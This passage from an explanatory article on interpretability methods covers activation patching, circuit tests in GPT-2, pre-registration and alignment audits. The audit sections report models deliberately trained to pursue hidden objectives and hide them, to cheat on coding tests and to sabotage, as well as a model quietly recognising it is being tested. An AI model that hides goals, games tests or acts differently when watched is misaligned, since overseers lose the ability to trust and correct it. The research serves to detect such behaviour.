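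Their example is a tiny network from the original paper. For an input x, it computes three activations, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. Only the third carries the input to the output, so both sides regard it as the faithful direction. If the input is 1 and the researcher patches the third activation from a run with input 5, the output becomes 5, as it should. But when Wu and colleagues remove the disconnected part of this direction, the output is only 1.8, so their test classifies the faithful direction as an illusion.

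The example is less damaging than it looks because its result depends on scale. Removing part of a direction shortens it, and Wu and colleagues leave it short. They say their point would be stronger if they rescaled it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues did in their code. But rescaling returns the output to 5, so the faithful direction passes. The direction that mixes the first two activations, which Makelov and colleagues call illusory, also passes. The test can't distinguish the two directions in this network at either scale, so the example doesn't settle what happens in GPT-2.

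Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. The MLP patch made GPT-2 choose the other name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream patch. They interpret this as a failure to find anything, and point out that a 50% reduction in preference can be trivial. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505, such a reduction lowers it only to 0.5025. But GPT-2's preference was much stronger, with average odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a large effect for a single layer, since several parts of a model usually contribute to the output.

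The criticism of the Eiffel Tower experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a direction for each pair of facts and tested it on that same pair. A direction trained to turn one answer into another will probably do so, whether or not it represents anything more general.

The two groups agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment and also found the order of the names in the residual stream but hardly at all in the MLP layer. Both groups expect directions like the one Makelov and colleagues found to be common. They still disagree, partly about what makes an explanation false, and Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a good definition of a true one. The MLP layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and patching one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely because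 such signals would have to exist in nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of the model.

Their best evidence is a further control in which they replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. Finding such a direction is therefore no evidence that the layer learned anything about names, whether or not the direction should be called an illusion. Researchers who patch a single direction should also run the search on a randomised layer, patch the whole layer, and test the direction on examples that weren't used to find it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream where possible, because information from earlier parts of the model cannot bypass it at that position.

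## Testing a stated hypothesis, and how that can mislead

Controls like these are most convincing when the researcher chooses them, and decides what would count as failure, before seeing any results. One much-studied hypothesis is about how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". On 99.3% of sentences like this, the model gives the name that appears once (here "Mary") a higher probability than the repeated name ("John"). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) proposed that the model detects which name has appeared twice, excludes it, and outputs the other.

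### The steps of a test

Here is how a researcher might test this proposal:

1. Write the claim as a prediction. If the model avoids repeated names, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should make it choose "John" more often.
2. Name a rival explanation and work out what it predicts. Perhaps any extra sentence confuses the model, in which case repeating "John" should do just as much harm.
3. Fix the data, the measure and the threshold. The plan might be to write 1,000 sentences of each kind, count how often "John" gets the higher score, and accept the claim only if this happens at least 10 percentage points more often when the extra sentence repeats "Mary".
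4. Run the test on fresh sentences that played no part in forming the idea.
5. Report the result even if the prediction fails, along with any changes to the plan.

Wang and colleagues ran an experiment much like this, adding sentences such as "Mary had a good day." The model preferred the wrong name 0.7% of the time without an extra sentence, 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John", and 23.4% when it repeated "Mary". A gap this large would pass almost any sensible threshold, and it is strong evidence against the rival explanation.

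However, the experiment only concerns the model's behaviour. It doesn't show which parts of the network detect the repeated name, and the researchers admit that someone could have thought of these sentences without studying the circuit.

### How exploration shaped the circuit

The claim about the network's parts is much more detailed. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, and Wang and colleagues attribute most of the task to a circuit of 26 of them. Some of these heads detect at the second "John" that the name has appeared before. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name mover heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy that name.

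The researchers arrived at this account by working backwards from the output. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured only the direct effect on the logits. A few late heads had the largest effect. These heads put an average of 59% of their attention on "Mary", which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To test this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five most promoted tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers then looked for the heads that influence the name movers, and so on back to the start of the sentence.

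To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all the known ones at once. To their surprise, performance fell by only 5% because backup heads took over, and they added eight of these to the circuit. They were also surprised to find induction heads signalling where the first "John" was, instead of doing their usual job of predicting the next word.

The hypothesis came from many rounds of exploration and testing. The final tests used sentences from the same 15 templates as the exploration, so they are weaker evidence than tests on sentences someone else had written.

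### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let F be the average logit for "Mary" minus the average logit for "John". For the full model M, F is 3.56. To run the circuit C alone, the researchers replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. They then applied three criteria.

A circuit is faithful if it performs as well as the model. The circuit's score, F(C), was 0.46 below the model's score, F(M), of 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

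A faithful circuit can still leave things out. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit that contains only one route would be perfectly faithful. Completeness therefore asks what happens when the researcher removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

If K is the only route the researcher found, removing it breaks the circuit but not the model, so the difference between their scores is large. In a complete circuit, the difference is small for every K. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only some of them. The difference was small when they removed heads at random or removed a whole group with the same function. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which they searched for the most damaging sets by adding one head at a time.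 The difference then reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

Minimality asks whether every head is needed. For each head v, the researchers looked for a set K that makes this quantity large:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

Every head had an effect of at least 1% of the original score. This test is lenient because the researchers could choose a different K for each head and 1% is a small effect.

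They also tried a smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the right answer. Its score was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it was more faithful than the 26-head circuit. Someone who measured only faithfulness would have preferred it, even though it omits heads that affect the output.

### Causal scrubbing

These criteria test which heads belong in the circuit, but a head can belong there even if the researcher has misdescribed its job. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) presents a way to test those descriptions. The researcher first draws the hypothesis as a diagram that matches each step of the calculation to a part of the network. For example, a network might receive three numbers, and the hypothesis might be that part A checks whether the first is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, and part D combines the two checks. Under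 this hypothesis, the third number and part C don't matter.

The test then goes as follows:

1. Pick an input, such as (5, 6, 7).
2. Work backwards from the output. For each part in the diagram, replace its activation with one from a random input that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. For part A, (8, 0, 4) would do, because 8 is also above 3.
3. For each part that supposedly doesn't matter, use its activation on any random input.
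4. Repeat this for many inputs and compare the network's performance with its normal performance.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should make little difference. But if part A really checks whether the first number is above 6, replacing its activation on 5 with its activation on 8 will give later parts the wrong information, and performance will probably fall.

Redwood Research prefers swapping activations over setting them to zero, because a swap removes the information about the input but keeps the activation within its usual range.

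Wang and colleagues used similar reasoning on the heads that detect the repeated name. Replacing these heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that had different names in the same positions had almost no effect, but substituting outputs that indicated a different position did nearly as much damage as patching the heads that read them. This is good evidence that the heads mainly pass on the position of the first "John" rather than the name.

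Redwood Research acknowledges that causal scrubbing can't eliminate every wrong hypothesis. A vague hypothesis also passes easily. For example, the hypothesis that the whole network somehow computes the answer permits no swaps, so it gets a perfect score.

### Statistical tests of six circuits

Wang and colleagues' criteria ask for small or large differences without saying how small or large. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests with fixed thresholds. They define a circuit by its edges, the connections between heads and MLP layers, and their three strictest tests are:

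- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should each have a roughly even chance of outperforming the other.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To get edges that were probably useless, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

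They tested two circuits that programmers had built into a network and four that researchers had found in trained models.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two built by programmers | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Name completion (GPT-2 Small) | fail | fail | fail |
| Naming a later year (GPT-2 Small) | fail | fail | fail |

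Passing the equivalence or independence test is weaker evidence than it looks. The null hypothesis in both tests is that the circuit is ideal, so a flawed circuit can pass if the test isn't sensitive enough. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens.

Despite these failures, the name circuit was significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on its faithfulness. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that every head contributes, because a head can matter even if some of its connections don't.

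### Pre-registration and a missed threshold

A fixed threshold is much less useful if the researcher chose it after seeing the result. Pre-registration prevents this by having researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses, methods and analysis before they collect data. Psychologists adopted it after many published results failed to replicate. In a 2015 project, 97% of the original studies had reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

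In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) argues that behavioural experiments on AI need preregistration too, because researchers can rerun them in seconds for pennies. In a simulation of whether irrelevant numbers sway a model's estimates, 2,430 versions of the experiment gave results ranging from a strong effect to a strong effect in the opposite direction, and a researcher could report any of them. Many interpretability experiments are just as quick and inexpensive to rerun, and they also involve choices of design and analysis that can change the result. Vaccaro's preregistration template still allows exploration, but researchers have to disclose pilot runs and say which analyses are exploratory.

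Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, labels every analysis by status, such as pre-registered, exploratory or post hoc. One question was whether a model computes an intermediate value that it never writes. For example, if Maya has 30 stickers, receives 30 more and uses 13, the model might work out 60 on the way to 47. A probe that predicts the last digit of the sum from the model's activations could be calculating it from copies of the two original numbers. Merin therefore measured how much better the probe did than one given only the copies. This advantage also had to be larger for the sum than for other combinations of the numbers, such as their difference.

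The plan for the first study required a margin of 0.15 over the best of these other combinations. The margin was 0.118, so Merin labelled the result "unclear". A second study used new problems and stricter controls, with a threshold of 0.025 that Merin set after seeing the first result. This time the margin was 0.075, which passed the new threshold but would have failed the old one. Merin reports all of this, so readers can see that the second result is weaker evidence than they might assume from the word "passed".

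Merin also ran positive controls, which check that a test can detect something known to be there. One test changes the story so that a friend takes stickers instead of giving them. If the model computes what the problem requires, the difference should become easier to read than the sum. In a positive control, the first version of this test missed a value that a model was about to write down, so Merin replaced it with a version that passed two new controls. Without the positive control, a negative result from the first version could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the model hadn't computed the value.

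Pre-registering a rule doesn't help if the rule is bad. To test whether the model uses the sum, Merin replaced the part of the model's activations that seemed to represent it. The registered rule gave the verdict "not used". But the rule compared the effect of this replacement with the effect of replacing the difference, and later checks showed that this comparison could hide a real effect. Compared with random replacements, the effect was slightly above chance. Merin now considers the question unresolved.

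### 18,480 ways to analyse one task

Most pre-registered studies follow a single plan, although another team could have equally good reasons for a different one. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measured how much the choice of plan matters on GPT-2 Small's name task. The EU AI Act motivated the study because it requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems reach decisions, and such a document is of little use if a second competent analyst would contradict it.

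Mahale registered 18,480 specifications, each a different combination of settings for finding a circuit automatically. The settings all came from published implementations and included how the program estimates an edge's importance and what it puts in place of the edges it removes. One of the seven estimation methods crashed every time, which left 15,840 specifications. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the registered size rule, and the other 7,561 each produced one. A fixed program then wrote a short statement of whether each circuit was mostly in early, middle or late layers and whether it was sparse, moderate or distributed.

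The flip rate is the chance that two different specifications, picked at random, give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here F is the flip rate, N is the number of specifications, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum is over all statements. Suppose ten specifications give "early" five times, "late" three times and "middle" twice. The sum is 20 + 6 + 2 = 28, and the flip rate is 1 − 28/90, or about 0.69.

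Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. The most common statement, from 41% of the specifications, was that the circuit is distributed and mostly in early layers. The second most common, from 28%, was that it is sparse and mostly in late layers. If everyone used the same evaluation metric, the most influential setting, the flip rate would fall only to 59.4%.

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 edges. Among circuits with the same number of edges, the flip rate for the layers alone was 27.1%. This figure is fairer for readers who want to know where in the model the computation happens, but it also averages in the largest circuits, which all led to the same statement. At each size up to 2,000 edges, the flip rate for the full statement was between 34% and 58%.

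Mahale had also registered a comparison with random circuits of matching sizes. The comparison was precise, but its overall result was misleading because it mostly measured circuit size. The discovered circuits seemed less stable than the random ones, with a flip rate of 73% compared with 68%. But a random circuit with 1,000 edges or more touches every head and MLP layer, so it always gives the same statement. When Mahale compared circuits of the same size, the discovered ones were more stable, at 27% compared with 38% for the layers alone.

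Two teams could each pre-register a plan, follow it exactly, and publish contradictory accounts of the same model. Pre-registration stops a team from picking the most attractive result, but it doesn't show how many other reasonable plans would have led to the same result. To find that out, researchers have to run several plans and report the share that support the claim.

The study covers one small model and one task. It also tested automated discovery tools, while Wang and colleagues traced their circuit by hand, so the flip rate doesn't show that their account is wrong.

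### The same method on slightly different data

A search can also find different circuits when its settings stay the same. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, resampled a dataset 100 times, with each new version repeating some examples and omitting others, and searched for a circuit each time. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in either. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap was 0.56. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 edges each would share about 72. Paraphrasing the prompts changed the circuits less, with an average overlap of 0.80.

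An edge's effect depends on the input sentence. In exact calculations on GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation across inputs was often close to half the average effect. With a common fast approximation, it often exceeded the average. A few examples can therefore determine whether a borderline edge is included in the circuit.

More data would reduce this noise, but it wouldn't help if several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. On the task of naming a later year, one combination of settings produced a circuit of 10 edges in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and another produced one of 28. The two had only three edges in common, yet each disagreed with the full model on about 20% of inputs, so their error rates give no reason to prefer either one. The circuits for the name task also barely overlapped in some cases, but they disagreed with the model on about 70% of inputs or more, so none of them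 explained much.

Méloux and colleagues caution that unstable circuits don't prove that several explanations are equally good, because some of the instability could come from noise. They provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is above 0.8 across at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Questions that nobody asked

A test can also be sound and still leave out part of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues left every MLP layer in place while they tested the attention heads. Removing any single MLP layer except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. The circuit's score of 87% therefore depends partly on layers that the explanation doesn't describe, and a stricter test of the heads would not have revealed this.

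Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* describes the same weakness in a related method, where researchers must choose which hypotheses to test and may miss the real causal structure if they choose the wrong ones. The students who tested three hypotheses and overlooked the gorilla had a similar problem. Wang and colleagues found the backup heads only because they ablated all the name movers to see whether they had missed anything. A study plan can set aside time for such checks, as long as the researchers report them as exploratory and test whatever they find on new data.

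## Measuring how much the tools help an auditor

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model can't tell whether the model is safe or the search missed something. To measure how often searches miss things, researchers plant a hidden behaviour in a model and give it to auditors who don't know what the behaviour is. The researchers know the right answer, so they can score every audit. They can also compare tools by giving some auditors a feature browser and others only a chat window, then counting how many in each group succeed.

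### The hidden-objective game

The best-known test of this kind comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2025. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a version of the model used in that test, based on Claude Haiku 3.5. The first stage of training included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. According to these documents, reward models (the models that score replies during training) share 52 mistaken preferences, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and hide that it was doing so.

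To win, an auditor has to find the common cause of the model's quirks, which is that it does whatever it believes reward models will score highly. Noticing a single quirk, such as its habit of including chocolate in recipes, isn't enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of researchers who played the original game won. The winners had the model's weights and training data, while the fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies. This suggests that access matters a great deal, but it doesn't show how much the SAEs helped, because the winners could also search the training data.

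Four teams are too few to compare tools, and people can't replay the game once they know the answer. A language model can play many times because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that could chat with the audited model, use interpretability tools and search the training data. It won 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game to develop it.

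Interpretability tools and data search were both key to the agents' success, but the SAE had an unusual advantage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model and failed with one trained without the synthetic documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way of searching for those documents. A real audit might not offer this advantage, because the incriminating text might be very rare or absent.

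### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show whether it works in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. The team instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess to the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

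The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model it was auditing and usually had one extra tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them was right. Each audited model got 16 runs with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set of tools.

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
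| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's inputs and outputs. In text completion, the model continues a piece of raw text outside the chat format. In user sampling, it writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's reply. For each technique, a helper model generates many varied prompts and returns all the results. Without the helper, these techniques did no better than chatting with the model.

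SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model. The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group, the models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On models given the stronger training, these tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

The scoring doesn't penalise false alarms. An agent that makes nine false accusations and one correct one gets full marks, which would be a poor result in a real audit. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included harmless models for comparison. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so this is unlikely to be luck. However,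 the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

A tool can produce the right evidence without helping the auditor. One AuditBench model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. The SAE showed features for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", which were a relevant clue. But the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and coding, and never checked for this kind of cheating.

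Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. To measure how well each tool worked on its own, they ran it without an agent and had a language model judge whether the output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that scored well on this test often didn't improve the audits. Sometimes the agents hardly used the tool. For example, they never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it. In other cases the tool distracted the agents. Steering models towards honesty made them report faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated those.

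The SAE did help with one model, which is sceptical of AI regulation. On one version of it, agents with only chat found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs, and agents with the SAE found it in 8. The SAE showed features about AI governance, which led the agents to ask about policy. But text completion and prefilling with a helper each led to 15 successes, and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about activations) led to 14.

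Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and a person might have learned more from the same SAE output. The benchmark measures a tool and its user together, so its rankings could change with a more capable agent.

How much a tool helps could also depend on how the behaviour got into the model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) compares models that show the same quirk equally strongly but acquired it through different training. Activation oracles were much better at revealing the quirk in some models than in others, and few patterns held across quirks, tools and types of model. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, since nobody knows which of these models most resemble a future model with a real problem.

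### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, describe an activation in a paragraph instead of a list of features. An NLA consists of two modified copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector h in place of a word's vector and writes a description z of a few hundred tokens. The second, the reconstructor, tries to rebuild the vector from the description alone, producing ĥ. Training minimises the same reconstruction error as in an SAE, ‖h − ĥ‖². The verbaliser learns through reinforcement learning, with higher rewards for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions.

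The researchers report the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the NLA) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

If guessing the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 0.7. The NLAs in the paper reached FVEs between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true, and some early runs produced garbled text that still reconstructed the activations well. To prevent this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at a given point in a text. They admit that the prompt "leads the witness", so some of what sounds like a model's inner monologue may come from this first stage of training.

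Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests NLAs on the hidden-objective game, using an NLA and an SAE trained only on generic text. It reports that agents with the NLA but no access to the training data found the objective in 12% to 15% of runs. Agents without the NLA found it in less than 3% of runs, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, applied the NLA to the reply, and read descriptions that mentioned known biases of reward models. The SAE had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that connects them.

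This is an advantage over the SAE, although the agent still failed at least 85% of the time. Earlier work also helped the researchers choose a layer. It had located a feature for reward-model bias just before the model's midpoint, and they applied the NLA there. Explanations from NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific quirks but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to use.

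Data search could also make the NLA unnecessary. Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the fake study almost immediately, and the NLA did not help them. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there. The NLA did improve these agents' success rate.

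### Findings from the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used NLAs to investigate several kinds of odd behaviour. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, a distressed user mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

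In a second case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a calculator that the testers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the finding that the model worked out the answer before using the tool. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was reading the problem, and they influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

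The most important finding for safety testing was that the model may recognise tests without saying so. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each reply, had the NLA describe each activation, and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description referred to an evaluation. By this measure, the model was aware on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. It was also aware in 16% of tests for destructive actions while coding, although it never mentioned being tested in those transcripts. The figure for ordinary Claude.ai conversations was below 1%.

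Nobody can check these figures against what the model believed, so the researchers tested whether the figures changed when they should. Rewriting prompts to be more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations they tried. Steering the model towards or away from awareness of being tested also moved the measure as expected. The steering result is weaker evidence, because the researchers added a direction to the activations and then read those same activations. It shows that the NLA can detect the direction, whether or not the model normally uses it.

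The percentages themselves depend heavily on the rule for counting. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one in 50 would be

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05

The measure can also be too low. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than the NLA measure detected suspicion. The count also included descriptions like "Consistent with swebench task format", but a model can recognise a benchmark's format without this affecting what it does. The researchers recommend using the measure only to compare one set of conditions with another.

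### Descriptions that identify without being true

NLA explanations also contain invented details. For the couplet about the carrot and the rabbit, the NLA for Opus 4.6 produced the quotation "Wearing my white jacket", which doesn't appear in the prompt. An auditor can easily catch an invented quotation by checking the prompt, but can't easily check whether the model had a thought that the NLA attributes to it.

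Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about its details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at several neighbouring tokens. They therefore look for repeated themes and try to confirm what they find by other means. But they could test these patterns only on claims about the text. A claim about the model's thoughts might recur because it is true or because the verbaliser repeats a mistake.

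*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that the training objective itself is at fault. Successful reconstruction shows that the description contained enough information to identify the activation, but a false description can contain enough information too. If the verbaliser always wrote "a greedy king" for activations about tax law, the reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild them perfectly.

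Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, which rules out codes that depend on exact wording but not a code like the greedy king, which would survive translation. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses a similar method by Chalnev that provides evidence that the problem occurs in practice. The method's descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

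More training doesn't necessarily help. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested them along the way. Every score improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how the model did mental arithmetic and when a passage of prose was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. The verbaliser had probably replaced this information with details more useful for rebuilding the vector. Adding a short final stage that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made them vague.

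Their tests also show why the choice of baseline matters. Qwen3-8B was better at naming an essay writer's native language from NLA descriptions than from the essay, so the NLA revealed information that the model couldn't report. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the essay, did much better than Qwen3-8B did with either. An auditor with access to a stronger model may learn more by showing it the transcript.

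### Behaviour that nobody planted

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested the tools on behaviour that arose naturally. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 explanations of a piece of code. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. They collected thousands of such experiments, each with a measured result.

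A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, then read a transcript and a proposed change to the prompt, and estimated the probability that the change would make a large difference. Sometimes it could also use an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE on the model. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the tools shifted this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the shifts was distinguishable from zero. Predictors from OpenAI and Google gave the same overall result.

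The tools sometimes revealed relevant information, but they misled the predictor about as often. Their output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it, without connecting them. Among the claims where the change mattered, only 0.6% had an NLA description that stated the causal link.

Planted behaviours are easier to investigate because they can involve concepts unrelated to the conversation. If a model has learned to hide a secret word, that word may show up in its activations when nothing in the conversation relates to it, so an auditor can look for unrelated concepts. The cause of the random-number error was in the prompt, so this approach probably wouldn't have singled it out. Success in an auditing game may therefore overstate how useful a tool would be for explaining ordinary behaviour.

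This test excluded steering and patching, since a predictor that could intervene on the model could come close to running the experiment. The test is also only a stand-in for the cases where auditors need these tools. In those cases, they can't check the answer by editing the prompt.

Karvonen and colleagues raise a further doubt about the NLA case studies. They described four of the behaviours, including the language switching and the misreported calculation, without giving the causes, and asked two older Claude models to suggest likely causes. For every behaviour, both models included the cause that researchers had found with the NLA among their first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Whoever wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made the guessing easier. A list of guesses also doesn't show which one to pursue. The NLA may have been useful mainly because it gave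 the researchers a reason to check one explanation before the others.

### When the target is known in advance

An auditor who already knows what to look for has simpler options than an SAE. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) reviews two large comparisons. In the first, Kantamneni and colleagues trained classifiers for 113 tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than those trained directly on the model's activations, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong.

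The second comparison, AxBench, covered 500 concepts. Four simple methods, including asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected concepts better than the SAE did. Prompting and fine-tuning also worked better than the SAE for steering. Google DeepMind's own SAE classifiers had mostly failed to do better on unfamiliar data, and its team responded to results like these by giving SAE research a lower priority.

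The detection results make sense because an SAE calculates its features from the activations, so it can't add information. It could still have made the information easier to learn from a few examples, so the tests with scarce data were worth running. The steering result is more open to dispute. AxBench steered with whichever feature best predicted that a concept was present, but such a feature may have little effect on what the model writes. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov argued later in 2025 that SAEs are good for steering if researchers select the right features.

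### Are SAEs better for discovery?

Peng and colleagues propose that SAEs are much better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. They call a concept "unknown" if the researcher couldn't have named it in advance, even if it is a familiar one. SAEs did badly on tasks where the researcher supplied the concept and well on tasks where the goal was to find it.

Their main example is a method by Movva and colleagues for finding out what makes people click on news headlines. It trains an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picks the features that best predict clicks, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis, for example that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than asking a language model directly or using older methods for finding topics.

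They also explain why discovery can tolerate an unreliable feature. Once a feature has suggested "surprise", researchers can label the headlines for surprise themselves, without using the feature again. If the idea is wrong, they will find out from the new labels. A lie detector built on the same feature would keep repeating its mistakes. But relabeling protects only against false leads, not against missing a concept for which the SAE has no feature, which is the more dangerous error for an auditor who wants reassurance.

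Peng and colleagues drew their distinction by sorting other researchers' published results, so those results can't also confirm it. The auditing games are a better test, because finding a hidden behaviour counts as discovery by Peng and colleagues' definition. SAEs did poorly in them, so they apparently aren't always the right tool for discovery. They provided little benefit across AuditBench, and they didn't reliably help in the hidden-objective game when their training text left out the planted documents.

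In the successful cases, the researchers also had an outcome to rank the features by. Movva and colleagues had click counts, and the OpenAI team that found the toxic persona feature could compare a model before and after fine-tuning. The agents in AuditBench had only the most active features on 50 generic prompts, with nothing to indicate which were unusual. Comparing models also seems to help NLAs. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied NLAs to the difference between a secret-keeping model's activations and those of the original, and recovered the secret word for most of the models.

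AuditBench could show whether ranking the SAE features is what matters. One group of agents would get the features sorted by how much their activation had changed from the original Llama, and another would get the same features in random order. If the first group did no better, the case for SAEs as discovery tools would be much weaker, at least for auditing.

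## A worked case: are single neurons readable?

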